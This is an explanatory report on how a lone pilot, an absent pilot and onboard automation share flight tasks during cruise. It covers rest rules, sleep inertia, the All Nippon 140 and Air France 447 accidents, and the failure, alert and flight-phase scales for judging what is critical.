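# Dividing tasks between an intelligent system and a pilot away from the controls, and deciding what is flight-critical

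## Two pilots, their automation and the rules for leaving the seat

An airliner flies with at least two pilots, and for most of a flight both sit at the controls. During the cruise, the long and mostly level stretch between climb and descent, one of them sometimes leaves to use the lavatory, to deal with a problem in the cabin or, on long flights with a spare pilot aboard, to sleep. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep for two hours or more even when only two are aboard, while the other flies alone with more capable software. Each absence raises the problem of how to divide the work among the remaining pilot, the absent pilot and the automation.

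### The crew

Airline crews divide their work by role rather than by rank. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or, in cruise, nearly always through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks the pilot flying, handles the radio and the aircraft's systems, and can take over. The captain and first officer often swap these roles between flights, but the captain remains the "pilot in command", as the regulations call the position. Under the US airline rules, in eCFR's *Flight Operations*, the pilot in command is in charge of the aircraft and crew "during flight time" and has authority "without limitation" over the other crew members' duties. This wording does not tie command to the seat, so a captain who goes to the lavatory is still in command.

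Pilots learn their job as three tasks in order of priority: aviate, navigate, communicate. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) point out in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that two pilots normally share these tasks, but one must do all three while the other rests. Their report concludes a research project that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned on flying airliners with fewer pilots. In a companion study, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) take a more detailed list from the certification rules that set the minimum crew of a large aeroplane: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring engines and systems, and making command decisions.

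All of these involve cross-checking. When a controller clears the aircraft to a new altitude, the pilot monitoring reads the clearance back, the pilot flying sets the altitude, and both confirm it on the display. This routine catches slips with little effort. In one of the project's simulator trials, a pilot alone in the cockpit during a medical emergency in the cabin at first made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. It was corrected after the resting pilot had returned. One pilot in one trial is not enough to estimate an error rate, but cross-checking by a second pilot is meant to catch this kind of mistake.

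US rules explicitly require each pilot who is seated at the controls but not flying to carry out the monitoring tasks in the airline's manual. When that pilot leaves the seat, the duty does not pass to anyone else.

### What the automation does in cruise

Large airliners once carried as many as five people in the cockpit, including a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Equipment now does much of the work of those three, and in cruise three systems do most of it.

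The autopilot, together with automatic thrust control, holds a commanded altitude, heading or track, and speed. The flight management system (FMS), the navigation computer, stores the route, calculates the aircraft's position, predicts the time and fuel at each point ahead, and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The alerting system monitors the engines, the electrical and hydraulic supplies, the cabin pressure and much else, ranks each fault by urgency, and announces it by light, sound and text. On many aircraft types, it also displays the matching checklist.

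All of this equipment is designed for use with somebody in the seat. The FMS follows a route that a pilot has loaded, and an alert helps only if someone notices it and knows what to do. EASA's design guidance on such equipment, in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, concerns its use by crew members "from their normally seated positions".

An intelligent system is onboard software that interprets the flight situation and uses that interpretation to propose, choose or carry out tasks. It need not use machine learning, but it must do more than an autopilot that holds commanded values.

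The choice of a diversion airport illustrates the difference. Suppose a twin-engine airliner loses an engine halfway across an ocean. US rules require the pilot in command to land at the nearest suitable airport "in point of time". (After one engine failure on an aircraft with three or more engines, the pilot may fly to another airport if they reasonably decide that doing so is as safe.) Rutten, Zon and Roelen divide the planning into selecting an airport, checking the weather there and loading the arrival route into the FMS.

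The alerting system announces the failure and brings up the procedure. The autopilot keeps the aircraft on course but also keeps trying to hold the old altitude, so the aircraft loses speed until a pilot commands a descent to an altitude that one engine can sustain. Neither system helps choose an airport. The FMS does help, since many versions can list the nearest airports with the distance, time and fuel to each. But it ranks them by what it can calculate, and the airport at the top of the list may have a thunderstorm overhead or a closed runway. At present, the pilots judge which airport is suitable. Typically, one flies and talks to the controllers while the other collects the weather, and then they compare views.

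An intelligent system would judge which airport is "suitable". It would weigh the forecast, the runway length, the remaining fuel and the nature of the failure, and conclude that the second airport on the list is better than the first. It might then display a recommendation and stop, load the route and wait for a pilot to accept it, or turn the aircraft. The reasoning could be identical in all three cases, but a pilot would have to approve a different amount of it in each.

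### Leaving the seat

The European rule is CAT.OP.MPA.210. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's version, *CAT.OP.MPA.210 Crew members at stations*, gives the full wording. Every pilot on cockpit duty must be at the assigned station for take-off and landing. In all other phases, they must stay there unless they need to leave for duties connected with the operation or for physiological needs, and at least one suitably qualified pilot must remain at the controls at all times. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, a bulletin of May 2026, restates these terms for the European Union. It recommends, but does not require, that a second authorised person be in the cockpit during the absence. It also advises airlines that follow the recommendation to define when a pilot should not leave, such as during a handover between air traffic control units, and to specify how the cockpit should be set up for a pilot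 alone, including the use of autopilot and automatic thrust.

Under the US counterpart, section 121.543 of the federal aviation regulations, each required crew member must stay at the duty station with seat belt fastened during take-off and landing and en route. The rule allows absences for operational duties and physiological needs, as the European rules do, and also for a rest period if another pilot provides relief. A pilot relieving the captain must hold an airline transport pilot certificate and a rating for the aircraft type, and must be qualified to command that aircraft in cruise. A pilot relieving the first officer must be qualified to act as second in command en route.

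The two texts differ in emphasis. The European one explicitly requires a qualified pilot to remain at the controls. The American section has no such sentence, but it specifies who may replace a pilot who goes to rest. Neither text sets a time limit on a short absence or takes the automation into account, so the same rule applies whether an airliner's autopilot is excellent or poor.

### Controlled rest

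European rules also allow one pilot to sleep in the cockpit seat while the other flies. CAT.OP.MPA.210 requires the crew to stay alert, but if unexpected fatigue sets in and the workload permits, the commander may organise a "controlled rest", a short sleep planned on the day. *Mitigating fatigue on the flight deck* (Hilditch, Arsintescu and colleagues, 2020), a study of the practice at a long-haul airline, describes the nap as a voluntary, unscheduled remedy for unforeseen tiredness. Airlines may not build rosters around controlled rest, count it as a rest period or use it to justify a longer duty day. EASA's *FAQ n.47640* adds that it does not reset the 18-hour limit on time awake that airlines apply when planning standby duty.

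The UK CAA sets out the detailed procedure for controlled rest in *GM1 NCC.GEN.106(d) Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority*, its guidance for non-commercial flights. Only one pilot rests at a time, strapped in, with the seat positioned so that a sleeping pilot is unlikely to disturb the controls. The rest lasts at most 45 minutes, which should limit actual sleep to about 30 and so avoid deep sleep and the long grogginess after it. For the next 20 minutes the rested pilot should not have sole control of the aircraft. Rutten, Zon and Roelen cite the same 45 and 20 minutes from the European guidance for airlines. The rest must end at least 30 minutes before the descent begins, and an alarm, a device that monitors crew activity, or frequent checks by the cabin crew must keep the other pilot awake. In *Controlled rest on the flight deck*, the international pilots' federation IFALPA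 adds a briefing beforehand on expected weather and clearances, and notes that some airlines keep a third crew member in the cockpit throughout.

Under the British guidance, while a pilot rests, the crew should avoid any intervention in the aircraft's systems that would normally need a cross-check. This rule compensates for the missing pilot by postponing work, without requiring more of the equipment. That is sensible for 45 quiet minutes, but it fails when an intervention can't be postponed.

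The United States is stricter. The Federal Aviation Administration authorises in-flight naps only if an enlarged crew keeps two pilots on the flight deck, according to its advisory text as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

### eMCO and SiPO

On flights too long for two pilots' duty limits, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot and the crew take turns to sleep. European rules for such extended duty, as compiled by EASA, give each pilot at least 90 consecutive minutes of rest in flight, and two hours to those who will be at the controls for landing. Extended minimum crew operations (eMCO) would provide in-flight rest without the extra pilots, by having one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other rests. Roelen (2023), in *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework*, defines the concept as a way to extend flight time through rest in flight with the minimum crew, on condition that other means,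 such as a redesigned cockpit, help from the ground or detection of an incapacitated pilot, keep overall safety at the level of two-pilot flying. eMCO would also differ from controlled rest, in which a pilot naps in the cockpit seat. The European pilots' association ECA thinks the resting pilot would most likely be outside the flight deck, and Rutten, Zon and Roelen expect a segment to last 120 to 150 minutes, about three times the limit for controlled rest.

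Single-pilot operations (SiPO) go further, with one pilot for the whole flight, including take-off and landing. Small aircraft already fly this way, and some light business jets are approved for it. The HondaJet, for example, must have a working autopilot and its normal and emergency checklists at hand when one pilot flies it. The obstacle for airlines is a European rule, ORO.FC.200, which requires two pilots on commercial flights of any turbojet and of any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. One of the main reasons for the rule is the number of people aboard, because an accident to a large airliner can kill ten or a hundred times as many people as an accident to a small aeroplane. SiPO has no second pilot to call back to the controls, so the problem of recall arises only in eMCO and when a pilot leaves the seat on today's two-pilot flights.

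The manufacturers told EASA's researchers that an eMCO segment may begin only if the automatic flight control system is engaged, there is no failure that would require the crew to end the segment, and no one foresees weather, airspace or air traffic control problems that would force them to do so. Roelen gave only the first two conditions in 2023, but expected a ban over some terrain, such as high mountains. The third appears in the 2025 final report. Once the conditions are met, the two pilots hold a transition briefing on the state of the aircraft, the flight ahead, the procedures for abnormal events and the state they expect at the end of the segment. The simulator trials suggested adding a detailed discussion of alternate airports and their weather.

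These conditions are less definite than they appear. Two of the three refer to whatever would abort a segment, but Rutten, Zon and Roelen write that they cannot give detailed abort criteria for several events, including hazardous weather and closed airspace, because the criteria depend on the context of the flight and the state of the pilot flying. Yet the reported list includes a condition about the autopilot being on and none about that pilot's state, such as fatigue. The researchers also could not assess the systems meant to support the briefing because the manufacturers had not supplied the details. EASA has since concluded that, with present cockpits, the evidence does not sufficiently demonstrate safety equal to that of two pilots.

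In eMCO, as in a lavatory break, the second pilot is still on board and can return, but not immediately. Until then, the remaining pilot and the software share the work of flying the aircraft. What may the system do while a pilot is away? What justifies calling that pilot back, or acting before the pilot returns?

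## How absent a pilot is, and what it takes to return

How long the remaining pilot and the software must fly the aircraft without the other pilot depends on where that pilot has gone. A pilot who has stood up to stretch can be back at the controls in seconds, but one asleep in a bunk behind a locked door needs minutes to reach the seat and perhaps much longer to think clearly.

### Four states of absence

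A pilot resting in the cockpit seat is closer to the controls than any other absent pilot, but can still be hard to wake. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes an A320 simulator experiment in which pilots took off their headphones before sleeping and were given ear plugs and a sleeping mask. A pilot without headphones and with ear plugs in may not hear the radio or an ordinary remark, so the colleague may have to shout or shake the pilot's arm.

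A pilot standing in the cockpit hears speech and the louder alerts, and misses little except radio calls played only through the headset. The main hazard is turbulence, which can throw the pilot to the floor before they reach the seat.

On most airliners, the lavatory is outside the locked cockpit door. *Report on Solutions in Relation to Breaks Due to Physiological Needs* (van Drongelen, Karwal and Simons, 2024) estimates that a complete visit takes 5 to 10 minutes to urinate, 10 to 15 for a bowel movement and 10 to 20 for menstrual care. Queues add to this, and one pilot surveyed for the report had sometimes waited more than ten minutes for a lavatory shared with passengers. Another recalled that when he had stomach trouble, a first officer flew a holding pattern during the descent to give him more time to return. A pilot in the lavatory is awake and can think normally, but cannot always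 leave at once.

A pilot asleep in a rest area is the furthest away in every respect. Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon (2024), in *Sleep Inertia in Aviation*, note that pilots can sleep longer in a bunk or cabin than when napping in the cockpit seat, and so have a greater risk of waking groggy. After a single-pilot segment of two hours or more, this pilot will have missed changes in the weather, new clearances, minor faults and how the software responded to them.

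The table compares the four states. Its times are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

| State | How to reach the pilot | Time until seated | What the pilot will not know on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting in the seat | Voice or touch | Seconds after waking | Everything since falling asleep |
| Standing in the cockpit | Voice | A few seconds | Some radio calls and display changes |
| Awake in the lavatory | Interphone, or a knock by the cabin crew | About a minute, more if the pilot cannot leave at once | All radio calls and alerts since leaving |
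| Asleep in a rest area | Interphone or alarm | Two to three minutes | Up to two and a half hours of the flight |

How absent a pilot is depends on more than distance from the controls. A pilot asleep in the seat is closer than one in the lavatory, but the pilot in the lavatory is likely to be more useful in the first minutes after a call.

### Time to return

The time to return runs from the call to the absent pilot until that pilot is seated, fit and informed enough to act. It is the sum of five terms:

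time to return = call + waking + movement + recovery from sleep + briefing

Movement includes getting through the locked door. Two invented cases show how the terms add up.

| Term | Lavatory | Rest area |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Waking | 0 | 30 seconds |
| Movement | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Recovery from sleep | 0 | 20 minutes |
| Briefing | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
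| **Total** | **100 seconds** | **25 minutes 40 seconds** |

In the second case the pilot is in the seat after 2 minutes 40 seconds, and spends most of the remaining time waiting to think clearly again. The total depends heavily on this recovery time. With 35 minutes of recovery it rises to 40 minutes 40 seconds, and with none it falls to 5 minutes 40 seconds. Halving the walk to the cockpit would save only a minute.

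The sum assumes that each step begins only after the previous one ends. In practice some steps overlap, since a pilot who is still groggy can begin reading the displays. Emergencies can also lengthen the total, because the remaining pilot may be too busy to give a briefing when the other is ready for it. The sum is measured from the call, so it excludes any time the remaining pilot spends noticing the problem or hesitating to wake a colleague. The captains in the A320 experiment said they were quite hesitant to end the rest early, even though they quickly recognised that the closure of their destination airport required it.

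A pilot returning to the cockpit also makes work for the remaining pilot, who has to open the door. On 6 September 2011, the captain of All Nippon Airways flight 140, a Boeing 737-700 cruising at 41,000 feet from Okinawa to Tokyo, came back from the lavatory and signalled at the cockpit door. The first officer, alone at the controls, mistakenly turned the rudder trim control instead of the door-lock selector. The aircraft rolled more than 130 degrees to the left, pitched steeply nose-down and lost about 6,300 feet before the first officer recovered it. Two cabin attendants suffered minor injuries.

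The Japan Transport Safety Board's investigation report (2014) found that the first officer noticed the abnormal attitude late and that his recovery was partly inappropriate or insufficient. It attributed the mix-up partly to habits he had kept from an earlier version of the 737, and partly to the similar shape, size, placement and operation of the two controls. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft until the captain's return caused the emergency, while he was still outside the cockpit. A division of tasks should therefore include operating the door among the remaining pilot's duties. A cabin crew member in the cockpit could do this instead, which is one argument for EASA's recommendation that a second authorised person be there during an absence.

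### How long sleep inertia lasts

Sleep inertia accounts for most of the longer return time. The 20 minutes in the invented case match the recovery period after controlled rest. For the longer sleep of eMCO, EASA's working assumption was that sleep inertia lasts 30 minutes on average, during which nobody should expect the pilot to act or make decisions.

To test that assumption, Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues (2023), in *Duration of Sleep Inertia*, screened 1,413 abstracts and kept 70 studies, 45 of which had measured duration. The results ranged from no sleep inertia to 35 minutes. Two of the more finely timed experiments woke people from a one-hour nap at night. In one, reaction speed returned to normal after 9 to 15 minutes. In the other, reaction speed took 24 minutes to recover and logical reasoning took 27.

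The evidence does not establish 35 minutes as a safe upper limit. Most of the studies counted sleep inertia as over once performance no longer differed significantly from a baseline. With few participants, this can happen too early, because a modest but real impairment may not reach significance, and the experiments that Sauvet and colleagues reviewed had 14 subjects on average. They conclude from the literature that performance often returns to its pre-sleep level within 30 minutes. However, studies that measured for longer found that a fast initial recovery was followed by a slower one lasting at least an hour. In one of these, performance on an addition task kept improving for three and a half hours, although the participants had woken in the morning, when the body clock raises alertness anyway.

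Sauvet and colleagues report that sleep inertia is worse after too little sleep and during the biological night. Waking from deep sleep probably aggravates it too, though the evidence is mixed. In one study, people woken from deep sleep performed 41 per cent worse than before their nap, while those woken from lighter sleep did about as well as people who had stayed awake. A pilot called unexpectedly on an overnight flight could easily face all three conditions.

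How these findings apply to flying is uncertain. According to Ferraiuolo (2024), in *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting*, Dorothee Fischer told airline, pilot and manufacturer representatives that none of the reviewed studies had used pilots. Her team had hoped to translate results from standard laboratory tests into what a cockpit requires, but found that it could not. No one has the data to say, for example, that a pilot can safely read out a checklist after two minutes and choose an airport after twenty.

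Some remedies might shorten the recovery. The review rates short naps and caffeine highest, followed by light. In a study of military personnel, caffeine chewing gum took 6 to 12 minutes to take effect, so it would help more with a planned return than with a sudden one. Naps of up to 20 minutes largely avoid the problem, but a pilot limited to them would lose most of the rest that eMCO is supposed to provide. None of the studies tested these remedies in an aircraft.

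### The A320 simulator experiment

In an experiment by Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, professional pilots had their rest interrupted. Five two-man crews came to a simulator centre in Braunschweig at three in the morning, after about three and a half hours of sleep. At 6:30 each first officer lay back in the cockpit seat to sleep while the captain flew on alone.

The rest ended early for three crews. After 67 minutes, a controller announced that the destination had closed, which the crews had agreed would be a reason to wake the first officer. The right engine caught fire three minutes later. The two comparison crews completed the planned two and a half hours, and the first officer was woken 20 minutes before the end. Their engine fire came 40 minutes after the segment ended, about an hour after the first officer had woken.

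The table gives the average time from the start of the fire to each action.

| Action | Rest interrupted (3 crews) | Rest completed (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust lever to idle | 0.5 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Fire button pushed | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 | 2.3 |

The groups hardly differ up to the second extinguisher. The gap in the last row comes largely from one crew that took 11 minutes, and the researchers do not regard clearing the warning as time-critical. They conclude that sleep inertia did not slow the crews in this scenario, but urge caution because the sample was small. In the project's final report, Rutten and colleagues also write that the experiment showed no effect on crew performance.

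The result is weak evidence that a woken pilot is fit to act. The researchers planned for ten crews to fly both versions, so that they could compare each crew with itself. In ten months they recruited five crews, each of which flew once, and they ran no significance tests. Such tests could have shown little, because even if all three interrupted crews had been slower than both comparison crews, that ordering would occur by chance one time in ten.

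The scenario also made the task easier for the woken first officers. Sensors recorded the sleep of two of the three. They had slept for 38 minutes on average, woke from the lightest stage of sleep and had been awake for nearly four minutes when the fire began. They were already in the cockpit, and it was morning. An engine fire calls for a practised drill whose steps appear on a display, and the captain had been awake throughout. The measured times are for the whole crew, so they could conceal a first officer's slow response if the captain was quick.

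Judgement is a harder test, and the researchers had arranged the weather so that no diversion airport was clearly best. However, they did not analyse the crews' choices because the sample was too small. They suggest that speed may have been the wrong measure, since sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more. But the literature review they cite for this found that most studies reported speed to be at least as impaired as accuracy.

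In one of the interrupted crews, the first officer did not consider himself fit to act, and the captain carried out both pilots' tasks and checked his own work as best he could. The first officer was awake and in his seat, but by the definition above he had not returned. Another captain said that after the airport closed he had worked more slowly to give his colleague time to wake up. He wondered afterwards whether arrangements of this kind might lead pilots into unsafe decisions elsewhere.

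Four of the five captains themselves reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly nodded off, though they were not allowed their usual coffee and snacks during the experiment. So the pilot who makes the call and gives the briefing may be barely more alert than the one who receives it.

### Why pilots resisted a fixed recovery period

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to keep the woken pilot out of the work for a set time, as the eMCO procedure did in the project's simulator trials. Rutten and colleagues report that most participants in the trials on handling failures had difficulty keeping to this recovery period. Several called a fixed time artificial and unworkable in real operations, and especially unrealistic when the resting pilot was the pilot in command.

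The last point raises a legal problem as much as a practical one. A woken captain is still in command and responsible for the outcome of an emergency, yet the procedure excludes the captain from decisions about it, so a junior first officer would have to tell the captain to wait.

Pilots in the A320 experiment objected for a different reason. They found it artificial to sit beside a colleague for 20 minutes without interacting, and they thought talking might clear the grogginess faster. Nobody has tested that idea on flight crews, but it is plausible. A silent wait also delays the briefing.

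Leaving the decision to the woken pilot is no better, because people judge their own state badly after waking. Sauvet and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants performed worse on an attention test after a 30-minute nap at night but rated their performance as significantly better. Rutten and colleagues do not trust self-assessment either, but they also expect pilots to ignore a fixed waiting period, especially when something has gone wrong. They break the rule in their own analysis, where they assume that in a fire the remaining pilot will immediately wake the other, who may be asked to fight the fire while still groggy.

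A more workable rule would limit tasks instead of contact. A newly woken pilot might talk, read displays and call out checklist items, while the remaining pilot keeps the controls and the software checks any value the woken pilot enters. Rutten and colleagues ask for similar guidelines that specify which information and decisions a waking pilot can safely handle. Until someone tests pilots on such tasks, any line between safe and unsafe ones will be a guess, but following a cautious guess may still protect crews better than having a strict rule that they would ignore.

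### When the only pilot at the controls needs the lavatory

In eMCO the remaining pilot may also have to leave the controls. Two unnamed manufacturers described their plans to van Drongelen and colleagues. One would put a lavatory inside the cockpit. A pilot using it would have no view of the instruments and no contact with air traffic control, while the other pilot slept in a bunk outside the cockpit. For a few minutes no qualified pilot would be at the controls, which current European rules forbid.

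The second manufacturer would never let the lone pilot leave the controls. Pilots would use the lavatory before each segment, and the resting pilot's break would last at most two and a half hours. A lone pilot who could not wait until the break ended to use the lavatory would wake the resting pilot and stay at the controls until that pilot's sleep inertia had passed. A pilot who could not wait that long would count as incapacitated.

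In the invented rest-area case, the wait would be more than 25 minutes. Among the 6,092 pilots who answered the researchers' survey question on toilet breaks in flight, the average interval between breaks was 2 hours 9 minutes and the median was two hours. At least half of them therefore usually go sooner than a two-and-a-half-hour segment would allow. These figures reflect habit rather than how long pilots can wait, and the medical literature suggests that most healthy people can manage two to three hours if they go beforehand. Van Drongelen and colleagues conclude that the segment would suit a large part of the pilot population, but that pilots would still need to interrupt it relatively often.

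Delaying a toilet break can also impair a pilot's performance. The report cites experiments in which a strong urge to urinate slowed reactions and impaired working memory and sustained attention. The researchers also considered nappies, urine bags, a pump-driven device made for military pilots and a special diet, and rejected all of them for airline use on medical, practical or ethical grounds.

Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) take the objection further in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*. They argue that many mild and common conditions can send a pilot to the lavatory without warning, and that a pilot with diarrhoea or abdominal cramps might have to declare an incapacitation. They also reject the comparison with today's long-haul flights, on which resting pilots have ample time to wake up and at least two others are always awake in the cockpit or able to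 be there. Ries Simons co-wrote both this commentary and the report on toilet breaks, so neither independently confirms the other, but the basic claim that some pilots will need to use the lavatory hardly needs confirmation.

The disagreement is about which risk to accept. Under the first plan, nobody is at the controls, but a wide-awake pilot is a few steps away and could be back in well under a minute if the software raised an alarm. Under the second, somebody is always in the seat, but for a while it may be a pilot who has just woken up or one who is distracted by an urgent need for the lavatory. The first plan relies far more on the software, which would have to fly the aircraft, detect trouble and summon the pilot with nobody watching. As van Drongelen and colleagues describe them, neither manufacturer's plan comes with evidence that the risk is acceptable.

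The second plan also reduces rest, because ending a segment early wakes the sleeping pilot, who may then be more tired at landing than the crew had planned. If airlines one day use eMCO to extend duty hours, a single toilet break could leave a crew without enough permitted time to reach the destination. The pilots in the A320 experiment suggested shorter segments, or segments whose length varied with the time of day and the need for rest. Shorter segments would mean shorter waits for the toilet and less boredom, but more handovers.

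### The transition briefing and the system's record

Each handover requires a transition briefing. When a rested pilot returns to duty as planned, Rutten and colleagues expect the two pilots to review the state of the aircraft and the flight, go through what happened during the absence, and agree who will do what next. European guidance on controlled rest specifies only an "appropriate briefing" after the recovery period, and there is no equivalent European guidance for changeovers on flights with extra pilots.

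The researchers advise that, after an interrupted rest, the crew hold the briefing only once the remaining pilot has dealt with the immediate actions and the returning pilot has sufficiently recovered. Until then, the returning pilot should catch up alone, using status pages, weather updates and the navigation log. The researchers want the aircraft to help by summarizing how important values changed during the absence and giving an overview of relevant messages from controllers. Text messages between pilots and controllers would make this easier than voice radio, because they can be read later. In the A320 experiment, the crews had no specific procedure for this briefing and reported that it was hard to come together as a crew again.

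Besides temperatures and fuel quantities, the returning pilot needs to know which tasks the intelligent system chose or carried out, why, and whether a human agreed. The following record is invented.

| Time | Action | Reason | Who decided | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:52 | Turned 20 nautical miles left of the route | Storm ahead | System proposed, remaining pilot accepted | Rejoin the route at 02:35 |
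| 02:10 | Changed the preferred diversion airport | Fog forecast at the first choice | System alone | No pilot has checked the new airport |
| 02:18 | Proposed a climb to 39,000 feet | Lower fuel use | Remaining pilot refused | Reports of turbulence at that altitude |

The second entry deserves the most attention because no pilot has checked it. The third did not change the flight, but without it the returning pilot might suggest the same climb and reopen a settled question. A useful display would start with the present state of the aircraft and anything the system is about to do, then list decisions that no pilot has reviewed, and leave the full history for later. It should also mark sensor readings that may be unreliable. A complete chronological log would be easier to build but much harder to use in a three-minute briefing.

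### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, times the captain's absence almost to the second. The flight carried three pilots, so two co-pilots were at the controls while he rested. He listened to their handover briefing, which lasted just over two minutes, and left the cockpit at about 2:02 Universal Time.

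The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, after ice crystals had obstructed the airspeed probes. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to nearly 38,000 feet and stalled because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. From 2:10:50 the other co-pilot called the captain several times. The captain returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42, less than a minute after the first call.

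The situation he returned to was misleading. The aircraft was back at about 35,000 feet, close to the altitude where he had left it, but was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds and stopped around the time he arrived, because the measured speeds had become too low for the system to treat its data as valid. According to the BEA, he would have needed to question the co-pilots about the sequence of events to diagnose the problem, but the urgency of the situation and the stress in his colleague's voice prevented this. None of the three pilots identified the stall aloud before the recording ended at 2:14:28.

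The call and the walk took under a minute, much as in the invented lavatory case, and the BEA's account does not depend on sleep inertia. By the definition used here, the captain never returned, because he did not complete the last step. He was in the cockpit for two minutes and 46 seconds without learning what had happened in the minute and a half before he came in.

A short record of that minute and a half might have helped him: airspeed lost, autopilot off, nose raised, almost 3,000 feet gained, stall warning. We can't know whether he would have read it in a falling aircraft, or believed it after the airspeed readings had proved false. A three-minute briefing, however good, would have taken longer than the time left in the flight. In an emergency this fast, the returning pilot can take in a line or two at most, and the pilots at the controls have to begin the recovery without waiting.

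## What counts as flight-critical

The co-pilots of Air France 447 had no time to wait for the captain, because the aircraft was minutes from hitting the ocean. Most events in cruise leave more time, and many do not affect safety. Pilots, engineers and regulators call the serious ones "critical", but they judge seriousness on different scales: how bad the consequences could be, how soon the crew must respond, or the phase of flight. The same event can rank high on one scale and low on another. Regulators did not design any of these scales to determine whether a response can wait for an absent pilot.

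### Failure classes

Before an airliner can enter service, its manufacturer must show that more harmful failures are less likely. The US requirement is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on meeting it, sorts "failure conditions" into five classes. A failure condition is a state, caused at least partly by failures or errors, that affects the aircraft or the people on it. Its class depends partly on the phase of flight and conditions outside the aircraft.

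| Class | Effect on the aircraft and occupants | Effect on the pilots | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Significantly more work, or discomfort | 1 in 100,000 |
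| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Too much work or distress to perform tasks reliably | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | 1 in 1 billion |

The limits are orders of magnitude, and the one for minor failures is only a reference value that manufacturers do not have to prove they meet. Each limit is an average rate, the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur on all aircraft of the type divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 50,000 hours, for a total of 50 million hours. A failure at the major limit would occur about 500 times, and one at the hazardous limit about five times. One at the catastrophic limit would probably never occur, since the expected number is 0.05. The rule also forbids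 designs in which a single failure has catastrophic effects.

In its history of the rule, the FAA uses a narrower term, "safety-critical function", to mean a function whose failure when needed would be catastrophic. American military specifications apply "flight-critical", "safety-critical" and "mission-critical" to functions that may need backup equipment. These terms help engineers decide what to duplicate. They are less useful to a pilot after something has failed, because a limit on how often a failure may occur does not show how long the crew has to deal with it.

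The class also does not depend on whether the law requires the equipment. The FAA notes that a compulsory transponder, which identifies the aircraft to controllers, may have only minor failure conditions. An optional autopilot may still have catastrophic ones. This matters during an absence, when the remaining pilot relies on the autopilot more than a full crew would.

### Alert classes

Cockpit alerts follow a different scale, based on urgency. Under the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), a warning requires the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response. A caution also requires immediate awareness, but the response can come later. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings are red, cautions amber or yellow, and advisories any colour except red or green. Warnings and cautions must reach the pilots through at least two senses, usually sight and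 hearing. The FAA says EASA published its own version of the rule in June 2011, almost eight months after the US one.

Some dangers leave pilots too little time to hear a general alarm and then check the displays. For these, the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) recommends a distinct voice message or tone and a distinct visual alert directly in front of each pilot. Its examples of such dangers are sudden wind changes and flying dangerously close to the ground.

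Advisories work less well for a lone pilot. They normally appear only on a display, in an area the crew is expected to scan from time to time. With two pilots, one may notice what the other misses. A lone pilot who is talking to a controller or studying a chart may not see an advisory for some time.

Designers could compensate for a pilot's absence by making some alerts more prominent. The FAA already accepts that certain alerts may need a higher urgency in some phases of flight. But it warns in the same guidance that frequent false or unnecessary alerts add to the crew's workload and reduce trust, so pilots may ignore a real one. Turning every advisory into a caution would therefore be a poor substitute for the second pilot.

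### Critical phases of flight

The "sterile cockpit" rule, section 121.542 of the US regulations, defines criticality by phase of flight. The critical phases are taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. During these phases, crew members may perform only duties needed for the safe operation of the aircraft. They may not, for example, eat a meal, chat about unrelated matters or call the company to order galley supplies.

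In their report on single-pilot operations, Rutten and colleagues rank take-off, initial climb, approach and landing as the most critical phases. A slow or incomplete transfer of control from an incapacitated pilot to an automated system is most likely to cause an accident when the aircraft is near the ground.

By this definition, nothing that happens in cruise is critical, not even an explosive loss of cabin pressure. The definition helps in planning when an absent pilot must return, but an emergency can bring the critical phases forward. Suppose an aircraft diverts to an airport half an hour away and descends through 10,000 feet ten minutes before landing. It would enter a critical phase after 20 minutes, but the sleeping pilot in the invented rest-area case needed more than 25 minutes to return. The remaining pilot would begin the approach without the other's full help.

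### Six events on the three scales

The table applies the three scales to six events on a twin-engine airliner cruising at 35,000 feet with both pilots seated. The classifications are illustrative, since real ones depend on the aircraft type and the details of the event. The galley fault is an oven that does not heat.

| Event | Failure class | Alert class | Critical phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid depressurisation | Hazardous, or catastrophic if nobody responds | Warning | No |
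| Collision-avoidance command | Not a failure | Warning | No |
| Engine failure | Major | Caution | No |
| Confirmed fuel leak | Hazardous, or catastrophic if the fuel runs out | Caution, advisory or none | No |
| Passenger medical emergency | Not a failure | None | No |
| Galley fault | No safety effect | None | No |

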